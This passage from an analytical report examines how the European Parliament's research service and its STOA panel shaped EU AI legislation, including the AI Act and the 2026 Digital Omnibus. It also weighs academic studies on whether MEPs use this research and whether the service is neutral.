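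The negotiators dropped the term during the trilogues. In the final Act, they instead removed the requirement that biometric data identify someone, which dealt with much of the same problem without a second category.

### STOA's events and its claim of influence

STOA takes credit for "feeding the discussions" in Parliament that led to the AI Act in *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament's legislative term*, published by its own media service, the European Science-Media Hub. The piece also calls STOA's work "fundamental" in preparing discussions of five other digital laws, including the Data Act and the Digital Services Act. It gives no example of an amendment, a meeting or an MEP who used a study.

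The Panel makes more modest claims on STOA's *AI-related activities* web page. It says that it began looking at AI before the 2019–2024 term and wants to improve the "quality and coherence" of policymaking. It cites the AIDA committee, rather than any of its own studies, to show that Parliament was a leader on AI.

The claim that STOA fed discussions is probably true in a loose sense. AIDA cited STOA studies while Tudorache chaired it, so he had good reason to know about the Panel's work. But STOA could have fed many discussions without changing the text of the law, and in its own accounts it does not link its work to any specific part of that text.

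STOA's Centre for AI had the best timing, because the Panel set it up at the end of 2019, more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act. Its role was to commission studies and hold events, so MEPs could learn about AI there before they had a bill to amend. This might have mattered more than a late study, though it would leave fewer traces in the text.

The later workshops had less opportunity to influence Parliament's position. STOA held one on generative AI on 7 November 2023, almost five months after Parliament had adopted its position and a month before the trilogues ended. France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for foundation models that month, so the workshop could still have given Parliament's negotiators arguments for defending their text. But it came too late to be the source of the idea of regulating these models, which was in the committees' report by May.

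The Act had been in force for eight months when STOA held its April 2025 workshop. MEPs could use what they heard there to question the Commission about implementing the law, or to prepare for changes to it. The June 2026 workshop came three months after Parliament took its position on the first changes to the Act.

### The 2026 amendment of the Act

The Commission proposed those changes, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. IMCO and LIBE again shared the lead, with Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara as rapporteurs. The Commission did not publish a full impact assessment, so EPRS had none to appraise. MEPs who wanted an independent estimate of what a delay would cost, or of who would be left unprotected, had to request one.

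Parliament supported the delay in March 2026. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications* reports that developers of high-risk systems would have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. Kokalari publicly argued for the delay on the grounds of competitiveness and the Commission's failure to publish its guidelines on time. "Companies now need clarity on whether they are high risk or not," she said. Everyone following the law knew the Commission had missed its deadline, so she did not need a study to make this argument.

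The new date came from the Commission, which had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest date for these rules to apply. MEPs also agreed to let companies process sensitive personal data, such as biometrics, to detect bias in their systems. The Commission had proposed this too, and it went against Benifei and Tudorache's 2022 draft, which removed an "additional legal basis for processing personal data". IMCO commissioned a study of the Omnibus, so the committee wanted some analysis of its own, but the Commission's text is enough to explain these two changes.

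The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It kept the December 2027 date for one group of high-risk systems and set an August 2028 date for others.

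## Do MEPs rely on EPRS, and is it neutral?

MEPs probably use EPRS more for background than for deciding what to ask for. Two recent academic studies differ on how much MEPs use and trust Parliament's in-house research. On AI, EPRS looks fairly neutral between political groups, but less so when Parliament's own role is at stake.

### What scholars have found

Revesz's doctoral thesis at the University of Portsmouth, *Expertise in supranational politics* (2023), compared four policymaking processes to see how good in-house expertise was and what difference it made. He used several kinds of data collection and process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step to find its causes. His summary of the thesis does not identify the four processes or mention AI, so his findings apply to AI only by analogy.

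Revesz found that in-house expertise had a "mid-range role" among policymakers' sources. In all four processes, this expertise gave them "interactional expertise", a term from the sociology of science for knowing enough about a field to talk to its specialists but not enough to do their work. This made MEPs better informed when they dealt with constituents and stakeholders. EPRS's work also helped them reframe debates when the facts were uncertain and the parties disagreed about the expert evidence. An MEP might use such knowledge to ask a lobbyist better questions about AI without ever changing an amendment, so a researcher would find no trace of it in the text.

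These effects were stronger outside the ordinary legislative procedure. The AI files seem to follow the same pattern, since in-house research is easier to trace in the robotics and AIDA resolutions than in the AI Act. Citation habits explain part of this contrast, but Revesz did not study citations alone, so his result suggests that actual use differs too.

Revesz was a visiting scholar at EPRS as part of his doctoral research, according to the University of Nottingham's *Nandor Revesz* page. The Conversation dates the visit to 2019. The visit probably gave him better access than most outsiders get, though it may also have made him more sympathetic to the service.

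Elomäki and Haapala (2023), in *Politics of expertise in the European Parliament*, give in-house research a smaller role. They analysed 133 interviews from the 2014–2019 and 2019–2024 terms, just over half of them with MEPs and most of the others with political group staff and MEPs' assistants. The interviewees rarely discussed the expertise of Parliament's administration and said much more about group advisers, their own staff and interest groups. One EPP member described how a group adviser had added and cut text in his draft report to match the group's priorities.

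Their silence about EPRS is weaker evidence than it seems, because the interviews came from a project on gender in the political groups. The general interview guide had direct questions about outside expertise and civil society organisations, but none about Parliament's research services. Even an MEP who read EPRS briefings every week might not have mentioned them.

Elomäki and Haapala also found that smaller groups tended to view the administration's research more favourably, while big groups relied more on their own expertise and networks. This may be because MEPs from small groups often have to cover subjects they know little about. Voss, Benifei and Tudorache, who led much of Parliament's work on AI between 2020 and 2023, belonged to the three largest groups, so they probably needed EPRS less than most of their colleagues.

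The clearest account of distrust in the interviews comes from an official in a policy department and concerns that official's unit, not EPRS. The unit covered economic policy, on which the groups disagree strongly, and tried hard not to offend any of them. Groups sometimes voted against study topics they considered too ideological. The unit also had to balance left-leaning and right-leaning experts, and some groups still doubted it could be neutral. EPRS may face similar pressure when it hires academics for a study, but probably less when its own analysts write a briefing that needs no vote.

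### How both findings can hold

The two studies are easiest to reconcile on how much MEPs use in-house research. If EPRS has a mid-range role, MEPs use some other sources more, and they are likely to name those when asked about expertise in general. The officials Elomäki and Haapala interviewed said it was a challenge to get MEPs to read their work at all, but an MEP can leave a study unread without thinking it biased.

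Findings on trust conflict more. Revesz found that policymakers considered EPRS expertise trustworthy and usable, while Elomäki and Haapala describe groups that treated studies with suspicion. The difference between EPRS and a policy department explains some of this, but probably less than the politics of each file.

Rosén and Tørnblad (2018), in *How does expert knowledge travel between EU institutions?*, followed Parliament's use of expertise on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a proposed trade deal between the EU and the United States. At first, MEPs used the Commission's expert input widely and hardly questioned it. Later, they referred to experts much less and challenged conclusions they had supported two years before. Rosén and Tørnblad suggest this was because the deal had become politicised. They did not study EPRS, but MEPs could also turn away from in-house research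 if an issue became politicised.

AI liability became more divisive in a similar way, so EPRS's 2024 study reached a more divided Parliament than its 2020 assessment had.

*From Advisor to Interparliamentary Networker* (Högenauer and Neuhold, 2026), a review of research on parliamentary staff, reports that MEPs delegate more to Parliament's officials on files with little political importance. The AI Act was a very prominent file, so MEPs may well have relied less on EPRS for it than for an ordinary technical law.

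### EPRS's own count

EPRS also tracks how Parliament uses its research. Hiller wrote its review of impact assessment and added value work in the 2019–2024 term, according to the catalogue European Sources Online, so a manager was reporting on the kind of work he had directed. The 12-page review devotes little more than a page each to the uptake of EPRS's added value research and to direct references to its evaluations of existing laws.

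The totals EPRS reports are its own staff's counts of references to their work, and the staff have a reason to count generously. Direct references are also an unreliable measure, as the mislabelled studies in AIDA's preamble show.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) has examined the Commission's response to Parliament in far more detail. With another department, it produced a 3,305-page study of how the Commission responded to requests in Parliament's non-legislative resolutions. The study has an entry for each resolution, including AIDA's 2022 report. A similar record of what MEPs did with EPRS studies would settle many of the open questions about how they use its research on AI.

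### Did new information change MEPs' positions on AI?

Two studies of Parliament's AI debates give some idea of how far new information moved MEPs. Neither measures EPRS's influence.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the narratives in parliamentary documents on AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works. Throughout the period, the documents expressed a belief that governments can steer AI effectively and called for coordinated regulation. Even the release of ChatGPT in 2022 had little effect on these narratives, so a briefing probably would not have changed how MEPs talked about AI either.

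But MEPs can keep describing AI in the same way and still change the law they want. They added rules for foundation models between the rapporteurs' 2022 draft and the committees' 2023 report. New information may therefore have affected what MEPs wanted to regulate more than whether they wanted to regulate.

Chiappetta (2023), in *Navigating the AI frontier*, analysed what MEPs said at two AIDA hearings in autumn 2021, one on data strategy and one on bias. MEPs did not treat bias as a central subject at first, and gave it a separate hearing partly because of what experts told them. The bias hearing took place on 30 November, at the end of the month in which AIDA was due to produce its draft report, so what experts said there was more likely to affect amendments than the first draft.

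There is less sign that the experts changed anyone's mind. Kosma Złotowski, who later proposed rejecting the liability directive, asked whether a decision based on objective and well-structured data could still be discriminatory. He suggested that setting such decisions aside could amount to "manipulating the technology" for political ends. The experts said both the data and the technology were biased, but we cannot tell from a hearing transcript whether he accepted this.

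Chiappetta concludes that MEPs had a limited understanding of AI and that some saw it as sentient. One example is unconvincing. Gilles Lebreton, from the radical-right Identity and Democracy group, asked whether AI could now create its own selection criteria and so develop biases of "artificial origin". That is a reasonable question about machine learning, which he could ask without believing AI is sentient. Chiappetta also warns that party politics shaped MEPs' questions, which makes the hearings a poor guide to what any of them had learned.

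### Is EPRS neutral on AI?

EPRS could treat all political groups fairly and still favour Parliament over the Commission and the Council. In *The European Parliamentary Research Service*, Wolfs describes the creation of EPRS as a political strategy to strengthen Parliament against the other institutions. It followed a struggle between those who wanted strong, competing political groups, as in most national parliaments, and those who thought the main divide should be between institutions, as it is for the US Congress. Wolfs sees the founding of EPRS as a sign that the second view prevailed. A service founded on that view has good reason to help every group, but less reason to be impartial about Parliament's powers.

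There is a fairly good case that EPRS is neutral between political groups. Its blog, Epthinktank, describes serving all MEPs as the "central task" of the Members' Research Service. Anyone can read the AI briefings and check how they present the arguments. EPRS analysts still choose which critics to include, as they did in reporting calls for an outright ban on facial recognition. But they attributed those calls to the critics, so an MEP who opposed a ban could see whose view it was.

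Committees can influence what EPRS researches, because they choose the questions when they request work. A committee majority that wants a law is more likely to ask how to improve it than whether to drop it. The 2024 study of AI liability, for example, offered little to MEPs who opposed a directive. But a committee's request does not decide the findings, and EPRS appraised the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act without being asked. A greater danger than biased findings is probably that nobody requests research that would help the minority.

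The objection is stronger for European added value assessments, which start from something Parliament already wants. Evas did show some independence in the 2020 ethics assessment, where her figures supported a looser approach than JURI's. But it is much easier to disagree with a committee about what kind of EU action to take than to tell it that none is needed. An assessment that found no need for EU action would be better evidence of neutrality.

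STOA is closer to politics than the rest of EPRS because MEPs run its Panel and choose its projects. They can pick subjects that suit them, but outside academics write many of the studies. The 2021 biometrics study does not appear to favour either AI Act rapporteur, since its options were less strict than the full ban Benifei wanted but stricter than the draft he wrote with Tudorache.

Using outside authors makes it harder for Parliament's staff to bias a study, though academics bring their own opinions and Parliament still controls publication. *The European Parliament and the Reign of Activists and Experts* (2025) describes a study of universal criminal jurisdiction that Parliament commissioned, approved and published, then withdrew after pressure from a campaign group. The case shows that political pressure can continue after a study is published, though it did not concern AI and the article's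 abstract does not link it to EPRS.

Any EPRS bias against the Commission would probably show in its appraisals of the Commission's impact assessments, but Anglmayer and colleagues found that the average quality of these assessments had improved during the 2019–2024 term. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) gave the six assessments from 2024 an average of 3.5 out of 5. It also criticised the Commission's work, including the range of options considered. The criteria come partly from the Commission's own guidelines, which makes them harder for the Commission to dismiss, and partly from Parliament's resolutions and handbook.

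But EPRS studies Parliament's own amendments only on request, so it does not check both institutions in the same way. MEPs made hundreds of changes to the AI Act and could decide for themselves whether EPRS should examine what those changes would cost or achieve.

EPRS also helps present Parliament to the public, and lists support for "parliamentary outreach" as part of its work. *Examples of Parliament's impact* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2024), an EPRS paper dated 13 March 2024, the day Parliament approved the AI Act, uses cases from the 2019–2024 term to illustrate Parliament's powers. Explaining those powers to the public is a normal job for a parliament's staff, and a paper like this is unlikely to mislead an MEP who is writing amendments. The outreach role would be more of a problem if EPRS had to judge whether Parliament's changes had improved the AI Act, because a critical answer would undercut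 that outreach.

Parliament's staffing raises a different concern. Högenauer and Neuhold cite research that found political pressure over top jobs in Parliament's administration. Special competitions also let people who have worked for a political group for at least two terms become permanent officials. Högenauer and Neuhold do not say how far this affects EPRS. They also cite evidence that the jobs people hold in Parliament shape their behaviour more than their nationality or age does. A former group adviser who joins EPRS might therefore come to act like other officials, although a finding about nationality and age may not hold for years of loyalty to a party.
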